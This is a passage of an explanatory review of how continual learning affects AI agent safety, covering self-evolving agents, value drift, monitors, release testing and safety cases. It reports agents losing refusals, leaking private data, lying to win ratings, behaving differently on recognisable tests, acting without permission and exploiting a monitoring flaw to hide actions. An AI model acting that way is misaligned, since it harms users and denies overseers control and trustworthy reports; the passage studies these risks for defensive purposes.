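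The hand-written cases show how models respond to misleading records, but not how often an agent would build up such records by itself. The experimenters chose memories that favoured the bad action, and the service agent's prompt defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90. The simulated conversations are more realistic in this respect, but their results depend on how the simulated customer gives ratings. Under one rating prompt that Shao and colleagues print, only sales agents who lie about a product get high scores. This builds in the bad incentive, though real customers may also reward agents for behaviour a company doesn't want.

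### Reused tools and combined answers

When an agent writes a tool for one job and keeps it, any flaw in the tool carries over to later jobs. Suppose an agent writes a program that unpacks compressed archives but doesn't check the names of the files inside. The program will save a file whose name starts with "../" outside the chosen folder, so a malicious archive can overwrite system files the next time the agent uses the program.

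Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of jobs like this, a harmless one followed by one where security mattered. On average, the agents handled 65.5% of the second jobs unsafely. Just over half of these failures came from flaws in the saved tool, and the rest from careless use of a sound one. Agents that write new code for every job might make the same mistakes, but the experiment didn't include any for comparison, so the figures don't show that saving tools makes an agent less safe overall.

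In a separate test, Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked six models to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious model refused only 7.28% of the time. An agent could be this careless on its first day, but the lapse becomes more serious when the agent keeps the tool.

The workflow result has a simple statistical explanation. An automatic search improved a coding agent over 20 rounds and arrived at a process in which the model writes three answers and then picks the best. Accuracy on programming problems rose from 81.6% to 93.3%, but refusals of RedCode-Gen's requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. When Shao and colleagues examined the choices, they found that the selection step preferred detailed answers, and a refusal contains little detail. If the three answers were independent and the agent refused only when all three did, the refusal rate would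 be

0.363³ ≈ 0.048, or 4.8%,

which is close to the observed figure. In practice, a model tends to refuse the same requests each time, so this mechanism alone would probably leave more refusals than that. But it does show how a process with no harmful step can remove most of a model's refusals.

### Partial repairs

Shao and colleagues tried a simple repair for each part of the agent. For the weights, they added a short round of safety training on 1,000 pairs of answers. For the memory, they told the agent to treat its notes as references, not rules, and to decide for itself. For the workflow, they added an instruction to the selection step to avoid unsafe answers. Higher percentages in the table are safer.

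| Part | Measure | Before learning | After learning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Safe answers, HarmBench | 64.0 | 59.5 | 62.75 |
| Memory | Refusals, RedCode-Gen | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Workflow | Refusals, RedCode-Gen | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |

The memory repair did not reduce performance, since the agent still solved 60% of the software problems. For the service agents and others with hand-written memories, a similar instruction cut bad choices from 71.8% to 51.4%. Telling models to check downloaded projects for safety before packaging them produced the biggest improvement, raising refusals from 7.28% to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B. The effect was much weaker for Qwen2.5-72B, which suggests that the instruction helps only models that can already analyse code well.

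None of the repairs fully restored the original level of safety. The workflow repair, a warning, also relied on people finding the weak step after the damage had occurred. Developers can't easily add such a warning in advance because they don't know what the evolved workflow will look like.

### From one unsafe job to the next

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, traced how a harmful procedure carries over from one task to another. They gave agents 25 series of tasks that alternated between malicious requests and related harmless ones. Then they cleared the session, kept the skill files and set three harmless tasks. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method wrote unsafe procedures into their skill files, and 15 repeated the harm in the new session. An unsafe skill does damage only if the agent retrieves it for a later task and follows it, so Mao and colleagues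 propose checking skills both when an agent writes them and when it retrieves them.

Every series included malicious requests, so the experiment can't show whether ordinary work is enough to make an agent unsafe. Das and colleagues designed SEABench to test this. Its agents serve a fictional user whose 89 files include emails, bank records, medical appointments and travel plans. Each of the benchmark's 48 sequences begins with five harmless learning tasks that reward the agent for being more efficient, complete or consistent. In each sequence, the agent's weights stay fixed and it can revise only one part of itself: its standing instructions, its handling of memory, or its tools and skills.

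Das and colleagues then switch off learning and give the agent five safety tests. They compare it with a paired agent that uses the same model but has made no updates. The tests check whether an agent sends private information to people who don't need it, carries rules into a setting where they don't apply, states guesses as facts, or acts without the necessary approval. An agent can complete every test without doing any of these things.

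In one sequence, an agent running on Grok 4.3 added a permanent rule to its instructions requiring full membership numbers on all insurance and benefits paperwork. Later, Alice asked it to tell a friend, Bob, that she might be late for dinner. The agent included her bank account number, her balance and her insurance details in the message, but the paired agent did not.

Across 720 tests with three models, the agents that had learned completed 47.2% of tasks, compared with 35.7% for their paired agents. They also failed 316 (43.9%) of the safety tests. Kimi K2.5 failed most often (60.8%), followed by Grok 4.3 (40.8%) and GPT 5.6 Luna (30.0%). The failure rate also depended on what the agent could revise.

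| What the agent revised | Failures in 240 tests | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and skills | 134 (55.8%) | A procedure for one job runs in the wrong setting, or exposes private data |
| Standing instructions | 93 (38.8%) | A new "always" rule overrides an earlier safety rule |
| Memory | 89 (37.1%) | The agent keeps a fact or rule but loses the note of where it applies |

### Why a search can't measure how common failures are

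The paired agents, which received no updates, failed none of the 720 tests. This is weaker evidence against learning than it appears, because it follows mostly from how Das and colleagues chose the tests. For each sequence, they generated candidate tests automatically and kept five that the paired agent passed. A program then revised each test up to five times to find a version that the learning agent failed and the paired agent passed. A language model also had to judge that an earlier update had caused the failure.

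Das and colleagues define safety as an average. If A is an agent and Q is a distribution of tasks, then

J(A; Q) = the average of ψ(y, c) over tasks drawn from Q,

where y is what the agent does, c is the task's safety rule, and ψ is 1 if the agent keeps the rule and 0 if it breaks it. Self-evolution has made the agent less safe if J is lower after its updates than before. To estimate J, a researcher has to choose tasks without regard to the result. SEABench's search instead looks for tasks on which ψ is 0 for one agent and 1 for the other.

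An invented example shows how misleading the resulting rate could be. Suppose learning has no effect on safety and both agents fail any test at random 20% of the time. The chance that the learning agent fails a given version and the other passes is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. With the original test and five revisions, the chance of finding at least one such version is

1 − (1 − 0.16)⁶ ≈ 0.65.

The search would report that one agent fails 65% of the tests and the other none, although they are equally safe. The judge that assigns causes should filter out many such chance results, but Das and colleagues checked the accuracy only of the judges that assess safety and task completion.

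The results for all the versions that the search tried are more informative. The learning agents failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%) and the paired agents in 833 (24.3%). Only the learning agent failed in 514 cases, and only the paired agent failed in 242. This is good evidence that learning increased the risk on these tasks. The gap on everyday tasks may well be smaller, because the search kept revising tests to make the learning agent fail. Versions of the same test also resemble one another, so the 3,435 attempts provide less evidence than the same number of independent attempts would.

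Some of the failures are debatable too. The user who requested the message to Bob asked the agent to include complete membership numbers and "the specific banking details". An agent that obeys is careless with her privacy, but it is also doing what she asked. Other tests include an instruction to apply a "standing preference" from earlier work, which an agent can follow only if it has recorded such a preference.

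SEABench shows that ordinary requests can lead current models to write harmful rules for themselves and later act on them. To measure how often this happens, researchers would have to choose a random sample of real users' tasks before running either agent. They would need a separate comparison to identify which update caused a failure, because the paired agents differ in everything that one of them has learned.

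### Monitoring the reasoning

A model's written reasoning can show signs of some of these failures before it acts. Das and colleagues compared 480 records of Kimi K2.5's reasoning, half from agents that had learned. They looked for risks such as an unsupported claim or an unnecessary private detail, and tracked whether the agent corrected each one. Agents that had learned left 46.6% of the risks in their final plan, compared with 27.8% for agents that had not. They also overrode a safety limit in 39.2% of records, compared with 20.8% without learning.

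They used these patterns to build a monitor that checks the agent's plan before its answer goes out:

1. A language model, GPT 5.6 Sol, labels each step of the reasoning and links every correction to the risk it resolves.
2. A small classifier, trained on earlier records, flags those in which a risk seems to enter the plan and stay there.
3. GPT 5.6 Sol reads each flagged record and judges whether the risk is still present in the latest plan.

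On records that Das and colleagues set aside for testing, the monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs (70.9%) and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones (9.7%). It caught about nine in ten failures that arose from instructions or memory, but only 54.8% of those from tools and skills. For example, one agent wrote a tool that removed private details only on request. The agent's reasoning can look careful when it calls such a tool, because the fault is in the code. Catching these failures requires checking the output as well as the reasoning.

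The share of correct alarms would also be lower in ordinary use. Harmful outputs made up 41% of the test records, and 56 of the monitor's 67 alarms were right. If only 1% of outputs were harmful, 10,000 tasks would include 100 harmful outputs and 9,900 safe ones. At the same error rates, the monitor would catch 71 of the harmful outputs but also raise about 960 false alarms, so about 7% of its alarms would be right. The monitor could still be worth using if a false alarm just causes the agent to try again, but not if a person has to investigate each one.

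The monitor also needs the model's full reasoning. Grok 4.3's reasoning is encrypted, and GPT 5.6 Luna's is available only as summaries. In those summaries, the share of unresolved risks hardly differed between agents that had learned and agents that hadn't. A company that builds an assistant on somebody else's model may therefore be unable to monitor it this way.

### Lessons that the developer doesn't choose

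In the experiments so far, agents picked up bad rules and lost good habits, but nothing suggests they acquired new goals. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that continual learning could also change an agent's goals. New goals might spread between agents through a shared memory, but a single agent could also acquire them from its work or by thinking about its own values.

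Before release, a developer can remove training exercises that reward cheating, rewrite those that conflict with the values it wants the model to have, and add enough examples of good conduct to keep the model behaving well. An agent that does most of its learning after release goes through something like a further stage of training, in which the objective is success at its job and nobody has selected the material with safety in mind.

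The post compares this with what jobs do to people. Someone paid by the billable hour may become less honest about how she spends her time, and people in sales may become more manipulative. If the broadband company rewards its assistant for ending calls quickly, the assistant could learn to talk customers out of complaining. If that habit generalised, as writing insecure code did in Betley and colleagues' work, the assistant might become manipulative in unrelated conversations too. Jobs that last for weeks could have a further effect, because they reward an agent for planning towards distant results and doing whatever achieves them.

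This argument requires only that some workplaces have bad incentives. Its weak point is the step from a bad habit to a bad goal. The flattering version of GPT-4o and the refund agent show that systems learn to exploit the signals they receive, but not that either system had a goal beyond the next high rating, or that the habit spread to other kinds of work. Experiments on emergent misalignment make such spread plausible, but they used concentrated sets of bad examples, whereas a working agent would encounter bad examples among many ordinary ones.

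Continual learning could also weaken the protection that comes from filtering pretraining data. Developers can leave out dangerous material, such as knowledge useful for an attack or accounts of how an AI might deceive its overseers. Today's models can look such things up, but they can absorb only a limited amount within one context window. An agent with lasting memory could learn all of it after release. Filtering new material would help, but a malicious user could feed the agent one innocent-looking piece at a time, which is harder to detect than a complete set of training examples.

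### Values that become simpler and broader

Reflection could change an agent's goals even if its work contained no bad incentives. The AI researcher Richard Ngo uses the term "value systematization" for when an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. His main example is utilitarianism. A person who starts with ordinary moral views about promises, fairness and kindness may decide that they all matter because they increase welfare, and then care mainly about welfare. The broader value gives clear answers where the old ones conflicted, but it can also override them.

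Suppose a customer-service assistant starts with three values: keep customers' information private, tell them the truth and respect their decisions. After many cases in which these conflict, it concludes that all three are ways of protecting customers' interests. Its behavior stays the same in most conversations. But when a customer wants to cancel a service that the assistant thinks she needs, protecting her interests now seems to justify misleading her, even though nobody trained the assistant to lie.

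The results could also be good. Systematization can lead people to care about animal suffering, but it can also lead to the extreme view that killing everyone would be right because it would end all suffering. The concern in the post is that nobody can predict which way an agent's thinking would go.

Researchers dispute whether agents would reflect on their values at all. An agent has an obvious reason to think about strategies, but it can ask how best to finish a report without asking whether reports are worth writing. Developers might also train agents not to question their instructions. The post argues in response that an agent working towards a large goal has to ask whether each smaller goal is worth pursuing, so it will already have the habit of questioning goals. It acknowledges that this habit may not extend to the agent's most basic values, and that several other researchers disagree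 with its view.

It lists several things that could push an agent further:

- **Conflict:** an agent that should be both helpful and harmless has to decide which matters more when it can't be both.
- **Encouragement from developers:** Anthropic's written principles for Claude express the hope that Claude will reflect on its core values and come to endorse them as its own.
- **Unfamiliar situations:** where people have no settled preferences, an agent can't simply follow them and has to work out what they would endorse.
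- **New beliefs about the world:** an agent that values conscious beings might come to doubt that consciousness exists, and then have to decide what it cares about instead.

A chatbot without memory can already reflect in these ways, but only a continual learner could carry its conclusions into later work.

The post describes no experiment in which this happens to an agent at work, so the case for it rests on reasoning and on analogies with philosophers. Those analogies may not apply well to models. People who adopt a sweeping moral theory often go on behaving much as before, and a model strongly trained in particular habits might do the same. Researchers could test this directly by training a model to hold two conflicting values in different situations, letting it work through cases where both apply, and then checking whether it had lastingly put one above the other.

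### Limits on updates

According to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, all these risks are much worse if updates are unbounded and unreadable. Bounded updates limit how far an agent can move from the version its developer tested. Readable updates are in a form, such as text, that people or monitoring programs can inspect.

Shao and colleagues' results suggest that readable updates are easier to undo, but not necessarily safer. The coding agent's notes were plain text, yet its refusal rate still fell by 45 percentage points. A reviewer checking for dangerous instructions could easily approve notes on how to fix software. The workflow that removed most refusals also looked innocent. But removing the notes would bring back the original refusals, because the model's weights hadn't changed.

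If the weights do change, the post suggests repeating character training, which gives a model stable values and a consistent manner. A company could do a little of it each day before putting the updated model back to work. When Shao and colleagues gave a model safety training after self-play, it recovered about 3 of the 4.5 points it had lost on HarmBench, which gives the idea some support. But they did this only once, with a model that had never been very safe. Their method also needed people to supply examples and oversee the training, so a company would have to keep paying for that work as long as the agent kept learning.

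According to the post, AI companies are somewhat unlikely to release agents with unbounded, unreadable updates to the public, because text may be good enough for most office work. Such agents could still appear inside companies working on the hardest problems. Steven Byrnes, whom the post quotes, argues that inventing new fields would require changing the model's weights. If developers of freely available models release agents with unbounded updates that prove much more capable, other companies may feel pressure to follow.

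### Possible benefits for alignment

Lasting memory could also make agents easier to understand, because overseers could examine a record of what an agent has learned as well as its reasoning and actions. One commenter on the post suggests that what an agent chooses to remember may reveal its values better than what it tells people, because memories are harder to fake. Such a record would be most useful if it were written in ordinary language. Even numerical memories might be easier to interpret than the rest of a model, if each one corresponds to a particular piece of text.

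Agents that remember what they did and why could also give fuller accounts of their own behaviour. Some developers train models to confess when they have broken a rule, but by the time someone asks, the reasoning behind the action may no longer be in the model's context. A fuller account still depends on the agent being honest, and a detailed memory would also help a dishonest agent lie consistently.

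Corrections from users and developers could, in principle, make an agent more careful the longer it works. There is slight evidence of this in SEABench, where GPT 5.6 Luna, which had the lowest failure rate of the three models, often wrote safety reminders into its updates. But the reminders covered only narrow situations, and the model gave safety less weight outside them.

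## How can a system that keeps changing be tested and overseen?

A safety test measures a model as it was on the day of the test. The result remains valid until the next release if the weights never change, but becomes less informative with every update if the model learns from its users. If each user has a separate copy, testing one copy gives only limited information about the others.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates this with CodeBot, a hypothetical coding assistant whose weights change as programmers accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware and knows little about exploiting security flaws. Six months later, it may have learned a good deal about such flaws from security researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons. It may also refuse less often, because it learns to satisfy programmers who object to refusals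 and usually have an honest purpose. It could also learn to recognise the formal style of a safety test and behave more cautiously there than in ordinary use. These changes could all happen without an attacker. Shao and colleagues found that refusals fell after self-training, which makes CodeBot's loss of refusals plausible.

In her slides *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Stephanie Chan says that how serious the problem becomes depends on how many models there are, how often they update and how large the updates are. In one of her scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model, which learns about the business and updates every minute. In another, half the world's adults each have a personal assistant that keeps learning about their lives. Cursor can test Composer before each release because all its users share one model and a new version appears only every few hours.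 Nobody could run the same tests on billions of personal assistants, and a model that updates every minute would have changed before a long test finished.

Chan also warns that models may adapt to tests that developers run repeatedly. A developer can avoid the most direct form of this adaptation by testing a copy of the model and then discarding the copy. That doesn't work if testers pose as users of the live system, because the model then learns from the test sessions too.

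### Mapping what a system can become

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how a system learns, as well as what it does at release. The full state of a learning system, z, is too large to be a useful description, so they summarise the system in a behavioural profile, b. The profile covers what the system can do (its capabilities) and what it tends to do (its propensities), such as refusing requests or telling the truth. The behavioural trajectory is the path that b follows as the system learns.

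An assistant that has memorised a customer's billing record or gained permission to issue refunds can do new kinds of harm even if its general traits stay the same. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore treat facts and permissions separately from the profile. Traits can also change together unexpectedly, so testers can't measure only the ones an update was meant to affect. The researchers cite a case in which rewarding a "Nerdy" style of conversation made a model mention goblins more often.

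A developer would map the profiles that a system can reach by running many copies in a sandbox, a closed simulated environment, through the equivalent of weeks or months of use. The inputs can come from a script, from simulated users who react to what each copy does, or from each copy's own choices about what to do next. Scripts let testers repeat the same conditions, while simulated users reproduce how a system's behaviour affects what people ask it next. At regular intervals, the testers switch learning off, measure each copy's profile with ordinary tests and attacks, and switch learning on again. The results show how often normal use leads to a bad profile and how much effort an attacker would need to produce one.

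Rare failures are hard to find this way. If 1% of copies go bad, a sample of 300 will contain no bad copies about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A test of 300 simulated assistants could therefore find no bad copies when there are 10,000 among a million in real use, even if the simulated users behave exactly like real ones.

The sandbox also produces data for forecasting how a particular copy will change. Each run supplies examples of a state, the interactions that followed and the resulting profile, and a second model can learn to predict the profile from the state and interactions. The forecasts should be calibrated, so that about one in ten copies with a forecast risk of 10% later behave unacceptably. A developer could then pause a copy while it still behaves acceptably. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect mapping to be more useful against gradual change in ordinary use, and forecasting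 more useful against attackers, because it can flag a suspicious series of inputs.

Their position paper includes no experiments. The closest existing work they describe is by Bigelow and colleagues, who used a statistical model to predict how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence accumulates in its context window. Predicting those changes is much easier than forecasting months of changes to memory or weights.

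### Why forecasts may fail

Forecasting depends on similar copies staying similar when they have similar experiences. In a chaotic system they don't. A small initial difference δ between two copies grows to about

δ · e^(λt)

after t steps, where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is positive. Suppose the difference doubles with every session. A difference of 0.001 then exceeds 1 after ten sessions, and measuring the initial state ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only about three sessions. Weather forecasts have the same limit, although meteorologists understand the governing equations well.

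A system may also have several attractors, which are patterns of behaviour it settles into. A possible example is Shao and colleagues' simulated service agent, which behaved steadily until one well-rated refund changed its habits. A sandbox test that ended at round 50 would have missed the change.

Testers can show that a system is chaotic if two copies of it drift apart, or that it has a bad attractor if a single run ends badly. But no number of good runs can rule out either problem, and an attacker can search for the rare inputs that a sandbox missed.

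Pacchiardi and colleagues think developers may be able to design systems that avoid these problems. They suggest update rules that make differences between copies shrink, a limit on how much experience a system accumulates before forecasts become unreliable, and circuit breakers that pause or reverse learning when forecasts do become unreliable. They also suggest choosing a system's built-in motives carefully, since curiosity makes it less predictable and a preference for the familiar can trap it in one pattern. They don't discuss a drawback of shrinking differences. If two copies with different pasts become alike once they receive the same inputs, their early lessons fade, even though a personal assistant is supposed to remember them.

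Pacchiardi and colleagues also answer three objections. The first is that no general-purpose learner can avoid chaos and multiple attractors, and they reply that only experiments can settle the matter. The second is that existing output filters are enough. They agree that filters will still catch clearly harmful text, but say that developers set them up using the released version, so they may miss problems that develop later. The third is that developers already explore possible behaviour by fine-tuning and attacking a model before release. They reply that these tests don't cover what a particular copy goes on to experience.

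Developers could also test the system after every learning step, as researchers do with simpler learners. Pacchiardi and colleagues call this infeasible for general-purpose systems that learn separately for each user. They are probably right about personal assistants, but their argument is weaker for a shared model such as Composer, which Cursor already tests before each release.

### Releasing one update

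If the broadband company's customers all share one assistant, it can treat each round of training as a proposed release:

1. **Log the data.** The company records each conversation along with the model version, the actions taken, the outcome and any human intervention. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey on robots and other embodied systems, recommends similar records. Without the version number, nobody can tell which update a complaint concerns.
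2. **Train a copy.** The current version keeps serving customers while the company trains a candidate on the filtered data.
3. **Test the candidate.** With learning switched off, it answers questions on new skills, old skills and safety. The company keeps these questions out of the training data.
4. **Compare.** The company compares the results with those of the current version and of a fixed earlier one.
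5. **Release to a few users.** Perhaps 1% of customers get the candidate, chosen at random so that they resemble the rest.
6. **Monitor.** Software tracks complaints, refusals, refunds and unauthorised actions.
7. **Restore if necessary.** If something goes wrong, the company switches back to the saved checkpoint and removes the suspect data before training again.

Comparing a new version with its predecessor can stop a release. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the *Wall Street Journal* as reporting that the newer model was less honest about what it had done and more inclined to proceed without asking permission. GPT-6.1 Astra was a conventional new version, not a continual learner, but the same check applies to a weekly update.

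Monitoring remains necessary because tests before release miss some failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed in ways the company's tests had not covered, even though only a limited group of employees was using it. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model further and then restored limited access. It also added a monitor that reviews each session as a whole instead of single actions, and can pause the session until the user has looked at it. OpenAI reports that improvement on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use.

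Restoring an earlier checkpoint may not undo all the effects of a faulty version. If the faulty version wrote notes to a shared memory, the restored model will read them unless the company also restores a copy of the memory from the same date as the checkpoint. Other models trained on the faulty version's output will keep what they learned from it.

### How many test questions are enough?

Suppose the current version gives harmful answers to 1% of test prompts, and the company wants to know if an update has raised this to 2%. It accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference where there is none (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling (the power). If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, the number of prompts needed for each version is about

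n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

= 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300.

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the chosen significance and power. Using the same prompts for both versions can reduce the total, to about 800 if the new version repeats all the old failures and adds new ones. Prompts that closely resemble one another increase the total needed, because each provides less new information.

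Running 2,300 test prompts is manageable for one shared model. But if each of Chan's 500 companies had a new version every minute, testing all 720,000 versions produced in a day would take about 1.7 billion prompts. Detecting a smaller change, such as an increase in harmful answers from 1% to 1.1%, takes about 163,000 prompts per version, even for one company. For a service with ten million conversations a day, that increase could mean 10,000 more harmful answers daily.

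Frequent testing also produces more mistakes. A harmless update will look significantly worse 2.5% of the time, or about 44 false alarms a year for a model that updates every five hours. More seriously, an update that doubles the rate of harmful answers has a 20% chance of passing. If the company retrains the model slightly after each failed test and tries again, the chance that at least one of five equally bad candidates passes is about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). To correct for this, the company has to count its attempts and demand stronger evidence after each failure, even if it uses fresh test questions each time.

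### Comparing with a fixed baseline

A developer who compares each version only with the last can miss a slow decline. Suppose an assistant initially refuses 95% of dangerous requests, and the company allows each update to lower that rate by up to 0.2 percentage points. After 50 updates, the rate could fall to 85% even though every update passed. At Composer's pace, that would take less than 11 days.

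The company can prevent this by also comparing each candidate with the version it originally approved and limiting the total loss. With a limit of one point, the sixth loss of 0.2 points would block the release. The total loss is also easier to detect statistically because it is larger than the loss from any one update. The table uses the same significance and power as before.

| Updates since the baseline | Refusal rate | Prompts needed per version to detect the total loss |
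|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 190,000 |
| 10 | 93% | 2,200 |
| 50 | 85% | 140 |

The company still needs to compare the model with its previous version, because a model that gains five points and then loses four in one update is still above its baseline.

*ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for software that plans a car's path, scores every update against the version originally deployed. It also counts the situations that the software handles worse after an update, because the average score can stay the same when an update fixes 30 situations and breaks 30 others. The three earlier driving benchmarks in its comparison did neither.

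A fixed baseline can become outdated. If traffic law changes, the old version's answers are no longer correct. For such cases, Chan suggests testing for consistency, such as whether a self-driving car applies the current law the same way by day and by night. She also suggests monitoring a model's internal activity while it works with small classifiers, which need far less computation than having another language model read every answer. She doesn't think these methods are enough, and notes that nobody has yet applied them to continual learning.

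### Updates that people can read

These checks work for text and for weights, but a failed check is easier to act on with text. People can delete a harmful note, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that nobody has a reliable way to remove one learned pattern from a model's weights. Reviewers could also check where a note came from if its source were stored with it. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), for example, agents with frozen weights learn from feedback that arrives after each task, including the correct sequence of actions when they fail. A company could store each correction beside the note it led to.

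Being readable doesn't make an update harmless, as the ordinary-looking notes that nearly halved a coding agent's refusals showed. How much people can oversee also depends on the design of the memory:

- whether it stores words or numbers;
- whether anyone can trace why the agent retrieved a particular memory;
- whether people can detach the memories from the model;
- whether the agent has to reason about a memory in words before acting on it.

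Systems could store as text some of what they now learn by changing their weights. In prompt optimisation, which Biddulph and Carroll introduced in 2026, a model attempts many training tasks and receives rewards, as in reinforcement learning. A second model then reads the attempts and their rewards and writes a better system prompt, so people can read the strategies that earned the rewards. Biddulph and Carroll acknowledge that the method doesn't perform as well as training the weights, and that one prompt may not hold everything worth learning. A developer could use prompt optimisation for the updates that matter most for safety and train the weights for the rest.

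If companies choose early on to store AI systems' memories as text, that choice could last. Once they have built software for searching, sharing and correcting those memories, they would lose it by switching to an unreadable format, so the new method would have to perform much better to be worthwhile. But research that makes readable learning more effective may also speed up AI development as a whole. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, made chatbots safe enough for the public, but it probably also led to more dangerous abilities sooner.

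If weights do change, developers need other ways to examine them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests identifying the internal features that produce refusals, perhaps 50 of them, and checking that they still work after every batch of updates. This could reveal damage before the model's behaviour changes, but current methods describe fixed models, and a feature could stay the same while the rest of the model stops using it. To test whether an agent's principles are stable, researchers could also give a model a list of principles, let it propose changes, and pass the revised list to a fresh copy, repeating until a copy proposes none. Lists that change little would be safer starting points for agents that may later reflect on their values.

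### What oversight costs

Oversight takes computing power and time. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after July 2026, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the expanded system adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used to run the models it monitors. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. For likely serious violations, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false before they are expected to pause the activity. The company also reported significant costs and delays from moving its research to more secure systems.

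It is less clear how much these precautions reduce a system's ability. Training the weights beat memory programs in only one of the two set-ups tested in OpenClaw-RL, and the warning that made Shao and colleagues' coding agent more cautious about its notes didn't make it worse at fixing software. Neither experiment covered long, open-ended work, where weight updates may matter most.

Waiting for approval also means using an outdated model. *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026), a position paper, criticises periodic retraining because performance falls as the world changes, jumps after retraining and then falls again. It argues for a learner that decides when and how to update without human intervention. This is appealing where conditions change quickly and the system receives a reliable measure of its performance. But the flattering version of GPT-4o scored well on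 user approval while giving worse advice, and that score would have given a learner relying on it no signal to stop. A release check can also be automated. If it takes one hour, a model that updates every five hours loses little by waiting.

### What the NIST proof shows

Attackers can look for weaknesses even in a version that passes every test. In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof, which it presented as support for continuous monitoring and updating. The proof, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026) by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem to guardrails, the rules and filters that block forbidden prompts. Gödel's theorem shows that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every true statement.

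Vassilev considers a checker that accepts a statement only if it comes with a valid proof. One such statement is "every program that prints prompt x is longer than n bits". There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, but only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt, so the statement is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts. If the checker could verify it for one of them, a search program could try every prompt and every proof until it found such a case, and then print the prompt. The search program would need about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed amount of other code. If n is a million, storing it takes 20 bits and the other code might take 10,000. This short program would print a prompt that has been proved unprintable by any program of a million bits or fewer, which is a contradiction. The checker therefore can't verify the statement for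 any forbidden prompt.

Vassilev concludes that some harmful prompts will get past any set of guardrails. The proof alone doesn't establish this, because the statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of programs, not about whether a prompt is harmful. The conclusion is also false for a filter that rejects everything, though such a filter is useless. For filters that must let ordinary requests through, the better evidence is that people can disguise a request in endless ways, and that attacks on AI agents nearly always succeeded in research Vassilev cites.

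The result also doesn't apply to models that learn. It assumes fixed guardrails and doesn't cover how often attacks succeed or how a model's behaviour drifts. Vassilev recommends that organisations keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails against them, and prepare to limit damage and recover quickly. NIST acknowledges that this "will not completely solve the problem", and the aim is to make attacks too expensive. If a model keeps learning, the search should also include old attacks, because a later update could undo an earlier repair.

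*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), a preprint, claims to prove that no algorithm can always determine whether a system that rewrites itself will remain safe, and that using a more capable supervisor only moves the problem up a level. Results of this kind rule out a method that works for every possible program, but a developer needs an answer about only one system and can choose a design that is easier to check, such as one whose updates stay within set limits.

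### Safety cases before training continues

Other industries manage without complete proofs by requiring a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings complications that make AI harder to assess than aircraft or nuclear plants.

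The proposal moves the decision to an earlier point because a test before release can come too late if a model causes harm during training, as the Hugging Face attack showed. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the main guidelines. Developers should check training tasks for ways to cheat, penalise models that exploit them, and measure whether models recognise tests, with limits that block further progress if exceeded. They should also store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, and use live monitoring that can automatically pause a run.

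The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company. A continual learner such as Composer doesn't fit this division, because its users supply training data while they work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases as a process and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and then to public release. This process still treats development as a sequence of stages, whereas a continual learner would return to the training stage with every update.

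A safety case for such a system would have to justify the update process, because an argument about one checkpoint may not hold for the next. The broadband company might claim that no released version's refusal rate on dangerous requests will be more than one percentage point below the approved baseline. It would need evidence that its test prompts resemble real requests, that its release check can detect a drop of that size, and that it can restore an old version before much harm is done. Detecting a fall from 95% to 94% takes about 8,000 prompts per version, so even this modest claim would be hard to support for a model that updates every few hours.

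Outsiders also need to check the evidence. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after one gained limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this. A safety case that relied on the monitoring would have been wrong without anyone at the company knowing.

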